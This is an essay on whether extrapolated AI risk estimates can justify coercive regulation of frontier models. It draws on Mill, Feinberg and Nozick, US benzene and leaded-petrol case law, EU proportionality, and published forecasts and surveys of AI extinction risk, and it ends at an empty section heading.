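# Whether risk estimates drawn from AI tests can justify coercive regulation, and what should trigger it

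## The question, the argument and its terms

People disagree about whether a government may restrict the development of artificial intelligence because of harms that have not yet happened. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some researchers fear that these models or their successors will pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. There are no past cases from which to estimate this risk, so people who warn of it rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do under controlled conditions, and on theory about how more capable systems would behave.

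The observed-harm rule allows a government to force developers to stop or change course only after harm of a stated kind and size has occurred. The precautionary view holds that a credible threat of grave and irreversible harm can justify force before the harm occurs. Supporters of the observed-harm rule may still think AI is dangerous, and those who favor precaution may think extinction quite unlikely. The two sides disagree about what evidence a government needs before it gives an order, and about who should bear the loss when the evidence is inconclusive.

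### Degrees of coercion

Coercion here means a government command backed by penalties, which can range from mild to severe measures. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an agency about certain events, such as the training of a very large model or an accident caused by a model. An audit requirement obliges the developer to let outsiders inspect its models and records. A licensing requirement forbids the developer to build or release a system until an official agrees. A halt stops a particular project or withdraws a particular model, temporarily or permanently. Under a criminal ban, anyone who builds a certain type of system commits a crime and may go to prison.

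It is debatable whether these measures differ only in severity. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg identified liberty with the absence of legal coercion, yet wrote mainly about criminal law. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, an essay on his work, points out that a court injunction also coerces, and that a tax can in effect force people out of an activity. Feinberg replied that criminal punishment carries public condemnation as well as heavier penalties, and so differs in kind from a tax. Measures for regulating AI probably differ in a similar way, so an argument strong enough to defeat a criminal ban may not defeat a reporting duty. Much of the public disagreement over "regulating AI" comes from people having different measures in mind.

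### From a test result to an estimate of extinction

An extrapolated estimate is a figure or judgement about future harm that someone infers from tests, models or theory rather than from counted cases of that harm. Insurers, by contrast, price car accidents using records of millions of them. Inferring a risk of extinction from a laboratory test takes at least four steps. The test result has to reflect a real capability, the capability has to appear in the model's behaviour in use, that behaviour has to cause serious harm, and the harm has to grow until it kills everyone.

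Tests of a model's ability to attack computers show how much can go wrong in the first steps from a test result to a risk estimate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three evaluations in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. In the cheapest, HonestCyberEval, the testers give the model the pieces of code in which they have planted a flaw, which is help a real attacker doesn't get. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, so failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym, apparently the most expensive of the three, covers far more flaws from start to finish. A test can therefore rule out a risk more easily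 than it can establish one, provided that the testers drew out everything the model could do.

Some invented numbers show what happens further along. Each probability in the table assumes that the step in the row above has already happened.

| Link | Best guess | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result reflects a real capability | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| The capability appears in use, outside the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
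| That behaviour causes large-scale harm despite defences | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| The harm grows into extinction | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.0008 | 0.000003 | 0.043 |

The bottom row comes from multiplication:

P(extinction) = P(capability) × P(use, given capability) × P(harm, given use) × P(extinction, given harm)

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250, which is small even though none of the four guesses looks extreme. The product of the high guesses is about 14,000 times the product of the low ones, but that spread assumes that every link errs in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a standard calculation on a logarithmic scale reduces the factor to about 430. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because someone who misjudges how laboratory skill carries over into the world will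 probably misjudge several links at once.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last link in the chain. The high guess is 1.6 times the low guess for the first link, but 200 times the low guess for the last. A test that removed all doubt about the model's capability would reduce the overall spread only from a factor of about 14,000 to about 9,000. Better evaluations are worth having for other reasons, but with numbers like these they cannot turn an extinction estimate into a measurement. A regulator concerned with large-scale harm short of extinction can stop one link earlier, where the best guess is 4 per cent and the spread is a factor of about 70. Objections to extrapolation are therefore stronger against extinction estimates than against estimates of, say, a very damaging computer attack.

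Multiplying probabilities along one path favours the sceptic, because it leaves out every other path to the same outcome and so understates the total risk. A critic who splits a story into ten steps and puts a modest doubt on each can make nearly any outcome look very unlikely, including outcomes that later occur. A small probability can still matter. With eight billion people alive, a probability of 0.0008 corresponds to 6.4 million expected deaths, and even the low guess corresponds to 24,000.

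### The observed-harm argument

The case for waiting, put in its most orderly form, has five premises:

1. Whoever coerces bears the burden of proof.
2. Only evidence that others can check meets that burden.
3. Extrapolated estimates are not such evidence.
4. Harm will show itself in time to act.
5. Coercion has grave costs of its own, some of them irreversible.

The conclusion is that a government may not coerce AI developers until it has observed harm of a stated kind and size.

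The burden of proof in premise 1 has two parts: who must produce the evidence, and who gets their way if the evidence is inconclusive. The second part matters more in the AI case, because everyone expects the evidence to be inconclusive. Premise 2 guards against a government acting on the word of experts whose reasoning nobody else can repeat, but it does not demand certainty. Premise 3 applies that standard to figures like the one at the bottom of the table. It is plausible for the whole chain, because nobody can rerun the step from a large-scale disaster to extinction, but doubtful for the first link, because another laboratory can rerun a test and check the result.

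Premise 4 concerns lead time, the interval between the event that triggers a coercive measure and the harm the measure is meant to prevent. If AI harms grow gradually, with small disasters before large ones, a government that waits will lose something but will have time to respond. If the first clear harm is beyond recovery, waiting loses everything. In that case, a rule could set the right burden of proof and standard of evidence and still be a bad rule, because action would come too late. Premise 5 concerns the lasting harm that coercion can do, which counts against treating it as a low-risk precaution. A halted project might have helped to find a medicine, and patients may die without it. Companies can close and research groups can break up, and officials who gain a new power over computing cannot be relied on to give it back.

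The conclusion does not follow even if one grants all five premises. The first three rule out coercion based on extrapolated estimates, but they do not show that harm is the only alternative basis. A near miss is a real event outside the laboratory that did little damage but followed a path that could have led to much more, and other people can check what happened. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 might therefore accept a near miss as a trigger, meaning an observable event that brings a coercive measure into force under a rule stated in advance. The stricter conclusion requires a further reason why only completed harm can be a trigger.

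### Mill, Feinberg and Nozick on acting before harm

The usual philosophical ground for the argument is the harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". The word *prevent* matters as much as *harm*, since nobody can prevent what has already happened, though people who quote Mill against regulation tend to stress *harm*. In the fifth chapter, he says that "probability of damage", like damage itself, can justify interference but does not always do so. For example, he holds that an official who sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not wait until the crime is complete.

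This rules out Mill as an authority for a strict observed-harm rule, but he does give its supporters an argument. He wrote that the power to prevent is "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because one can fairly represent almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier. That concern applies strongly to general-purpose AI, since a model that helps with most intellectual work will also help with some criminal work. An official who had to show only that could forbid every model on the market.

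Mill's bridge example concerns a man who risks his own life, so it does not permit an AI developer to risk other people's lives. Mill thought that an onlooker may seize a man who starts to cross a bridge that has been found to be unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the onlooker should warn him and let him choose, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. The example is therefore not a general rule against coercing people on the basis of probabilities.

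The sale of poisons is a closer parallel, because poisons have both innocent and murderous uses. Mill would let the state require a label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the thing is poisonous. He would also let it require sellers to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He thought prohibition would be right only if poisons had no use except murder. Mill used Jeremy Bentham's phrase "preappointed evidence" for the register, which creates in advance the proof that a later inquiry may need. The idea poses a problem for premise 2, because AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own models. If a government must have evidence that others can check before it may even demand a report, it may never get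 any. It seems more sensible to let the standard of evidence rise with the severity of the measure.

Mill is also less protective of companies than his reputation suggests. He considered trade a social act that falls within society's jurisdiction. He defended free trade because it produces cheaper and better goods, and he thought it undeniable in principle that the state may enforce sanitary precautions or protect workers in dangerous occupations. When a ban keeps a product from the public, he thought the liberty at stake was the buyer's. Under premise 1, a government still owes a company reasons for restricting it, since Mill thought leaving people alone better than controlling them, other things being equal. But it owes a stronger justification to the people who would have used the model.

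Feinberg tried to make the harm principle precise enough for a legislature to use. According to *Harm Principles*, an article on the different forms the principle can take, he held that there is a presumption in favour of liberty, which coercive regulation has to rebut (premise 1). But his essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* treats preventing an "unreasonable risk of harm" as a relevant reason for criminal prohibition, on a par with preventing harm itself. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he added the rule that the graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct that threatens it.

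Extinction is about as grave as harm can be, so Feinberg's rule greatly lowers the required probability. The rule is hard to reconcile with a principle that disregards even the gravest threat until someone has been hurt. It is less clear whether the rule also defeats premise 3, because it requires a probability and doesn't help when some competent people put that probability at three in a million and others at four in a hundred. Someone could accept the rule and still argue that we have no usable estimate.

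Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, called this rule a "mediating maxim", a guide for applying a principle that is otherwise too vague to decide hard cases. Other maxims cover how to weigh the interest in liberty itself against the harm (premise 5), and how to avoid both blanket permission and blanket prohibition when many small contributions add up to a large harm. Feinberg also defended laws that punish people who fail to make an easy rescue, because he thought requiring people to help prevent harm can be as reasonable as forbidding them to cause it. By extension, an order to test a model or report an accident needs no special justification merely because it requires an action instead of forbidding one.

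The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick might be expected to support the observed-harm rule, but he thought coercion could be justified before any harm occurs. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a society without a state, in which most people hire an agency to protect them and a few independents enforce their own rights. An independent who retaliates against the wrong person may kill him. Nozick thought that some probability of such harm, short of certainty, is high enough to justify stopping the independent while the agency finds out whether he had a grievance. The AI counterpart would be a temporary halt while inspectors examine a model.

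Nozick considered a probability cutoff that falls as the harm becomes more severe, much like Feinberg's. In the exact version, an act violates a person's rights if the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed value. He found no principled way to choose that value. A tradition that treats stealing a penny as a rights violation recognises no minimum harm, so it offers no natural place to set the threshold. This is awkward for both sides, because the precautionary view needs a threshold above which coercion is allowed, and premise 1 needs an account of what would discharge the burden. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) proposes separating risk as probability from a sense of risk tied to what is normal, which might suit cases where nobody trusts the probability estimates.

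Nozick listed three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates those whom it actually harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone who bears the risk. He was not writing about extinction, but extinction rules out the second option, since no one would be left to pay or be paid. Compensating everyone at risk seemed to him enormously cumbersome even within one society, and it would be more so across the whole world. Prohibition is therefore the practical choice for sufficiently serious risks, which is an argument against waiting.

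Nozick's sympathy for the people who are restrained counts on the other side. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban makes him bear the full burden of other people's inability to tell in advance which drivers are dangerous. Nozick concluded that those who gain security from such a ban must compensate him for the disadvantage. A company might make the same argument about a model that would have turned out harmless. But Nozick denied compensation to a manufacturer forbidden to use a very risky but efficient process, because running such a process is rare, unlike driving, and the manufacturer usually has other profitable things to do. Most AI developers under a halt look more like the manufacturer. A company with no other business is a harder case, since Nozick allowed that compensation might be due to someone whose only livelihood the ban removes.

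Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger project of justifying the minimal state from natural rights fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, anyone who believes in rights and also believes that some risks are acceptable still faces Nozick's difficulty in deciding what probability of harm is too high.

### The two errors

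A government that has to decide before the facts are known can coerce needlessly or fail to coerce when it should.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| The government coerces | Harm averted, if the measure works | **Needless coercion:** lost products, research and liberty |
| The government does not coerce | **Failure to coerce:** the harm occurs, perhaps beyond repair | No loss |

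Let C stand for the loss from needless coercion, H for the extra loss from failing to coerce against a real danger, and p for the probability that the danger is real. If coercion would avert the harm completely, it has the lower expected loss when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If H is a thousand times C, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The invented best guess for extinction, 0.08 per cent, is just below the threshold, and the range from 0.0003 to 4.3 per cent extends both above and below it. Expected-loss reasoning therefore gives no firm answer, and the government's decision will depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the measure would avert the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 0.2 per cent, so a sceptic can also oppose a halt by arguing that it would not work.

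The formula contains Feinberg's rule, since a larger H lowers the probability that coercion requires. The rule becomes uncomfortable if H includes all the people who might ever have lived, because H then has no obvious upper limit and the threshold falls towards zero. Any danger that someone can describe would then justify any measure against it. Opponents of coercion can inflate C in the same way, by supposing that a halted AI system would have protected humanity from some other catastrophe. If both quantities can grow without limit, the formula constrains neither side. This seems a better reason for premise 2 than a general distrust of experts, because requiring evidence that others can check keeps both sides' invented catastrophes out of the calculation.

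### Proportionality

In the table of errors, coercion is a single choice, but a government can pick among measures that differ greatly in severity. European Union law has a binding standard for that choice, the principle of proportionality. According to Mougan and colleagues, a measure must be suitable, meaning that it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim and is applied consistently. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

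They apply the standard to a mild form of coercion. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and they use the standard to determine which evaluations a regulator may demand. To be suitable, a test should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk in question and scientifically rigorous, and it has to take account of how the model could lead to harm. Necessity means that if two tests are equally informative, the regulator may demand only the less burdensome one. The balancing step weighs what a test would reveal against its cost and its intrusion into the company's business, given the current estimate of the model's risk and how reliable that estimate is. In practice, this favours having developers start with cheap tests such as HonestCyberEval, with the regulator asking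 for costlier ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest danger.

The article does not discuss halts or bans, but its three requirements apply to EU measures in general, and a halt would be harder to justify under them. The regulator would have to explain why an audit or a restriction on particular uses could not achieve as much. The standard does not, however, require harm to have occurred first. EU law also binds regulators to the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues reconcile with the standard by giving considerable weight to further testing until confidence in the risk estimate is adequate. On that reading, uncertainty justifies ordering more tests well before it justifies ordering a halt.

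Premise 1 is partly right, because a regulator who wants a severe measure has to defend it against milder ones. But the final balance is still a matter of judgement, as Mougan and colleagues accept. EU courts leave the regulator some discretion where the assessment is complex, rests on evidence and could not be improved by a court in hindsight. In such cases the government gets part of the benefit of the doubt that would go to the developer under premise 1.

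## How US law treated the estimated risk of benzene

American courts have ruled on whether an agency may coerce companies on the basis of an extrapolated estimate. The best-known case concerned benzene, a chemical in petrol and industrial solvents whose vapour can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), with Justice Stevens writing the lead opinion.

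Nobody in the case denied that large amounts of benzene kill. The parties disputed the harm from amounts near the old limit, where nearly all the evidence was extrapolated from much heavier exposure. The case therefore tests premise 1, that whoever coerces bears the burden of proof, when the proof has to come from extrapolation.

### Extending the curve to low doses

A dose-response curve shows how the risk of a disease rises with exposure. Researchers can estimate the risk at high exposures from counted cases. *Leukemia and Benzene*, a review of the medical evidence, describes 10 cases of leukaemia among Italian workers between 1928 and 1938, and 24 leukaemia deaths in later surveys in Milan and Pavia. At low exposures, the extra deaths are too few to distinguish from the leukaemia deaths that would have occurred anyway, so researchers extend the curve by assuming its shape.

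Invented numbers can show how much the shape of the dose-response curve matters. Suppose benzene kills 100 of every 1,000 workers who spend their careers exposed to 100 ppm.

| Assumed shape of the curve | Deaths per 1,000 at 10 ppm | Deaths per 1,000 at 1 ppm | Deaths averted by the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep at low doses, then flatter (square root of the dose) | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| Proportional to the dose | 10 | 1 | 9 |
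| Proportional to the square of the dose | 1 | 0.01 | About 1 |
| No risk below 20 ppm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four curves fit the observation at 100 ppm exactly, so more data at that level would not help choose between them. Data at low doses would, but they are hard to get. In a study of 748 workers at two Ohio factories, researchers expected 1.4 leukaemia deaths even without benzene exposure, or nearly 190 per 100,000. On the squared curve, a career at 1 ppm adds one death per 100,000, which no realistic study could detect.

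Under the "one-hit" theory, a single molecule of a carcinogen can cause a mutation that grows into a tumour years later, which suggests that no dose is entirely safe. Industry witnesses replied that the body can break down the molecule, repair the DNA or destroy the mutated cell. Some scientists on both sides agreed that each person probably has a threshold, but thresholds seem to vary widely and nobody could calculate them. The World Health Organization nevertheless treats the risk from benzene in indoor air as proportional to its concentration, according to *Estimating the environmental burden of disease in children and adolescents in Germany*. It does so down to a lifetime risk of one in a million, at a concentration nearly 20,000 times lower than 1 ppm.

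### The 1978 rule

OSHA avoided choosing a dose-response curve. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the benzene rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. The policy placed the burden of proof on employers, who could not meet it. Even their own witnesses agreed that only a limit of zero was certain to protect every worker.

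There was little direct evidence of the risk at low exposures. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But they had probably also worked with other suspected carcinogens, and the researchers did not regard the result as proof. The Ohio study found seven deaths, where 1.4 would have been expected. It first put the exposures at no more than about 15 ppm, but other records showed levels in the hundreds of ppm.

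An industry witness drew a dose-response curve and estimated that current exposures would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of about 30,000. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. OSHA rejected the estimate, partly because it considered the exposure data too poor to support any curve. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

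### The Supreme Court's ruling

The statute allowed OSHA to issue standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing limit before it could lower that limit. It had to show that such a risk was more likely than not to exist, because the party proposing a rule normally bears the burden of proof and Congress had not said otherwise.

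Stevens worried about how far OSHA's reasoning would reach. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens. If evidence of cancer at high doses justified the strictest feasible limit on each one, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit. Mill had a similar fear about the power to prevent harm.

OSHA had objected that the burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens denied this and gave two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to the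 agency to decide, in the first instance, where to draw the line between them. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not need anything approaching scientific certainty. The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The industry's own estimate of one death in 2,000 was half the risk in his benzene example.

He also suggested a way to correct mistakes. OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to benzene below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results showed it was too lenient. Mill's register of poison sales would have served a similar purpose.

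The ruling is a weaker precedent than its usual summary suggests, because no opinion had a majority. Only two justices joined all of Stevens's opinion. Justice Powell did not join the part on the burden of proof, although he agreed that OSHA had failed to carry its burden. He thought the agency could rely on the weight of expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable estimate of the risk. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had improperly left a fundamental choice to OSHA.

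Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought that benzene posed a risk that nobody could quantify. The witness who drew the industry's curve had called his own estimate "slightly better than a guess". Leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear, and the 10 ppm limit dated only from 1971, so direct evidence about lower exposures was many years away. Marshall argued that if OSHA had to produce a number anyway, it would either do nothing or mislead the public with a figure built on arbitrary assumptions. Meanwhile, workers would bear the burden of the uncertainty. Stevens replied that OSHA had not seriously tried to estimate the risk, partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable.

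Marshall shared much of the sceptic's distrust of extrapolated numbers (premise 3), but he thought that poor numbers were a reason to let the agency act without them. With Powell, five justices would have allowed OSHA to regulate a risk it could not quantify.

Officials nevertheless adopted Stevens's test. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Labor applied it to cottonseed mills in 1985 and found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. The medical experts had all recommended health checks for the workers. However, the test does not require an agency to show that a rule is worth its cost. In its cotton dust ruling (1981), the Supreme Court upheld limits that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits.

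### The 1987 rule and the cost of the delay

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit, averaged over an eight-hour day, and set a short-term limit of 5 ppm like the one in the 1978 rule. This time the agency had estimated the risk. It predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, according to *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists. That risk is ten times the one in Stevens's example, and if risk rises in proportion to exposure, it would be near 100 per 1,000 at 10 ppm. NIOSH had recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm, but OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility. The limit in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, is still 1 ppm.

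The evidence had improved by then. *Benzene and leukemia* (Rinsky, Smith and colleagues, 1987) estimated each worker's total exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years of exposure. Workers with less than 40 ppm-years died of leukaemia at about the normal rate. The rate was about three times normal between 40 and 199 ppm-years, 12 times normal in the next group, and 66 times normal in the most heavily exposed group. Working for 45 years at 10 ppm gives 450 ppm-years, which falls in the highest group, and 45 years at 1 ppm gives 45, near the bottom of the second. If total exposure matters more than concentration, the study therefore included deaths at exposures comparable to a working lifetime at the disputed limits. There were still few deaths, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate ran from 1.5 to 6.4 times normal.

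Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that during the delay, from 1978 to 1987, about 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 breathed more. Using dose-response data from three studies, they calculated that exposures above 1 ppm in those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia.

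This figure is an extrapolated estimate, since nobody can identify which leukaemias benzene caused. It also includes deaths among the 370 workers whose exposure already exceeded the old limit, so better enforcement of that limit might have saved some of them. In *Review and update of leukemia risk potentially associated with occupational exposure*, Brett, Rodricks and Chinchilli (1989) found that risk assessments since the ruling differed mainly in their exposure estimates and their choice of dose-response curve. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989) argued that the curve is strongly nonlinear and may have a threshold. If that is right, the delay may have killed far fewer people than estimated.

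OSHA's 1978 cost figures add up to roughly $730 million over nine years. If the rule had prevented all the estimated deaths, it would have cost about $1.5 million per life saved at the high estimate of deaths and nearly $25 million at the low one, in the dollars of the time. The rule looks well worth its cost at $1.5 million per life, but at $25 million the money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say how large an error the government made by waiting.

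### Leaded petrol

Four years before the benzene ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to let an agency act on incomplete evidence. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The company argued that this required proof of actual harm.

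The court disagreed by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger exists before any harm occurs, so a law against endangering people must allow regulators to act on a risk. The effect of lead from petrol was hard to isolate because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. Wright accepted that the agency could draw a conclusion from many studies together even if none was conclusive alone. He also held that a less likely harm can endanger the public as much as a more likely one if it is more severe, which is close to Feinberg's later rule for legislatures.

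The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because they interpreted different statutes and neither court required the agency to wait for harm at the exposure it wanted to restrict. Wright gave the agency more room to infer a danger, while Stevens required the agency to make and defend that inference.

### How far the analogy reaches

These cases support premise 1 as a default. The regulator must justify its rule unless Congress says otherwise, as it did for pesticides, whose manufacturers must establish that their products remain safe. The cases count against premise 3 as a general claim, because a quantified estimate can meet the regulator's burden even when it extrapolates beyond the harm that has been counted. They also rule out a strict observed-harm rule under these two statutes. But the judges were interpreting existing laws and did not decide what evidence a legislature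 should want before passing a new one.

The result is harder to extend to extinction, which has no counted cases. Benzene researchers had deaths at high doses and knew that zero exposure causes no benzene deaths, so they were estimating the risk between two known points. As long as risk does not fall when exposure rises, every possible curve in the table must lie between 0 and 100 deaths per 1,000. An extinction estimate extrapolates from smaller harms and weaker systems to something worse than anyone has observed, so it has no known point at the upper end. There is also no agreed measure of dose. Computing power and test scores are candidates, but nobody knows how either relates to the number of deaths.

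Powell's willingness to rely on expert opinion would let an agency act without a number, but experts on AI disagree about whether there is any real risk of extinction. The experts on benzene agreed that it causes cancer, and Marshall stressed that the uncertainty was about the size of the rule's benefit, not its existence. The benzene rule was also a moderate measure that left the affected industries in business, and Congress had refused to let OSHA close plants on its own authority. The precedent therefore supports monitoring AI developers, or restricting a use of AI that has already caused countable harm, more than it supports halting development because of extinction risk.

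On the other hand, waiting is probably more dangerous when the risk is extinction than it was with benzene. When OSHA restored its benzene limit in 1987, it could still reduce workers' future exposure, although the limit came too late for some who had already breathed benzene for years. A government that waited too long to prevent extinction could not correct its mistake. Under Wright's principle, as under Feinberg's, a much smaller probability would be enough for a harm that large, but a court would still have to ask how that probability was estimated.

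## Published estimates of the probability of human extinction

Every published probability of human extinction from AI is an extrapolation. Some come from a forecasting contest, some from surveys of AI researchers, and a few from public statements by prominent people. They range from one in a million to more than one in ten, partly because people have answered different questions about different periods.

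Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the debate often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. A figure for "existential risk" may therefore cover only extinction, or it may also include a permanent loss of control, which can only raise the figure.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

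The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. According to an account by Hadshar and FRI, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages and wrote out their reasons. FRI offered prizes for good reasoning.

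A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction cannot collect a reward, and questions about 2050 or 2100 cannot be scored against outcomes for decades. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants also predicted each other's answers, and the most accurate received the best scores. The method assumes that careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, so that the best way to predict other careful forecasters' answers is to think carefully about the question.

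The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
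| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither outcome includes a world in which AI systems rule over a surviving humanity, so these figures are narrower than existential risk. For 2100, the extinction figure is about a fifth of the catastrophe figure for superforecasters and about a quarter for experts. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate of how participants saw the last step from a test result to extinction, but both groups seem to have thought that a catastrophe on this scale would have a substantial chance of killing nearly everyone.

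Forecasts varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they had little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

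It is also unclear how well the experts represented their field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many members of the movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

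When FRI tested wording on members of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1 per cent on one form and one in ten million on another. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among participants who had already considered the subject. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could account for the whole gap between experts and superforecasters.

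### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in its methods *FAQ* that the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it asked one group of respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 people. The question had no deadline and covered more than extinction, so these answers should be higher than the tournament's figures even if both groups held the same beliefs.

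AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median estimate had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Most people probably answer such a question with a round number, so the median can double when a fairly small group changes its mind. The mean suggests a more modest shift. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

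Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and it analysed 1,580 answers. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences where these companies now publish less. Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The check is reassuring about visible differences between groups, but it cannot show whether the more worried members of each group were more likely to reply.

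A larger sample would not show how much these people know about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps only people who already worry learn them. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, for example, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent.

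The surveys also show that people who give the same estimate can favour different policies. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to the worst outcomes, but only 34 per cent thought slower development would be best over the next five years, and as many preferred faster development. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

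### Estimates by individuals

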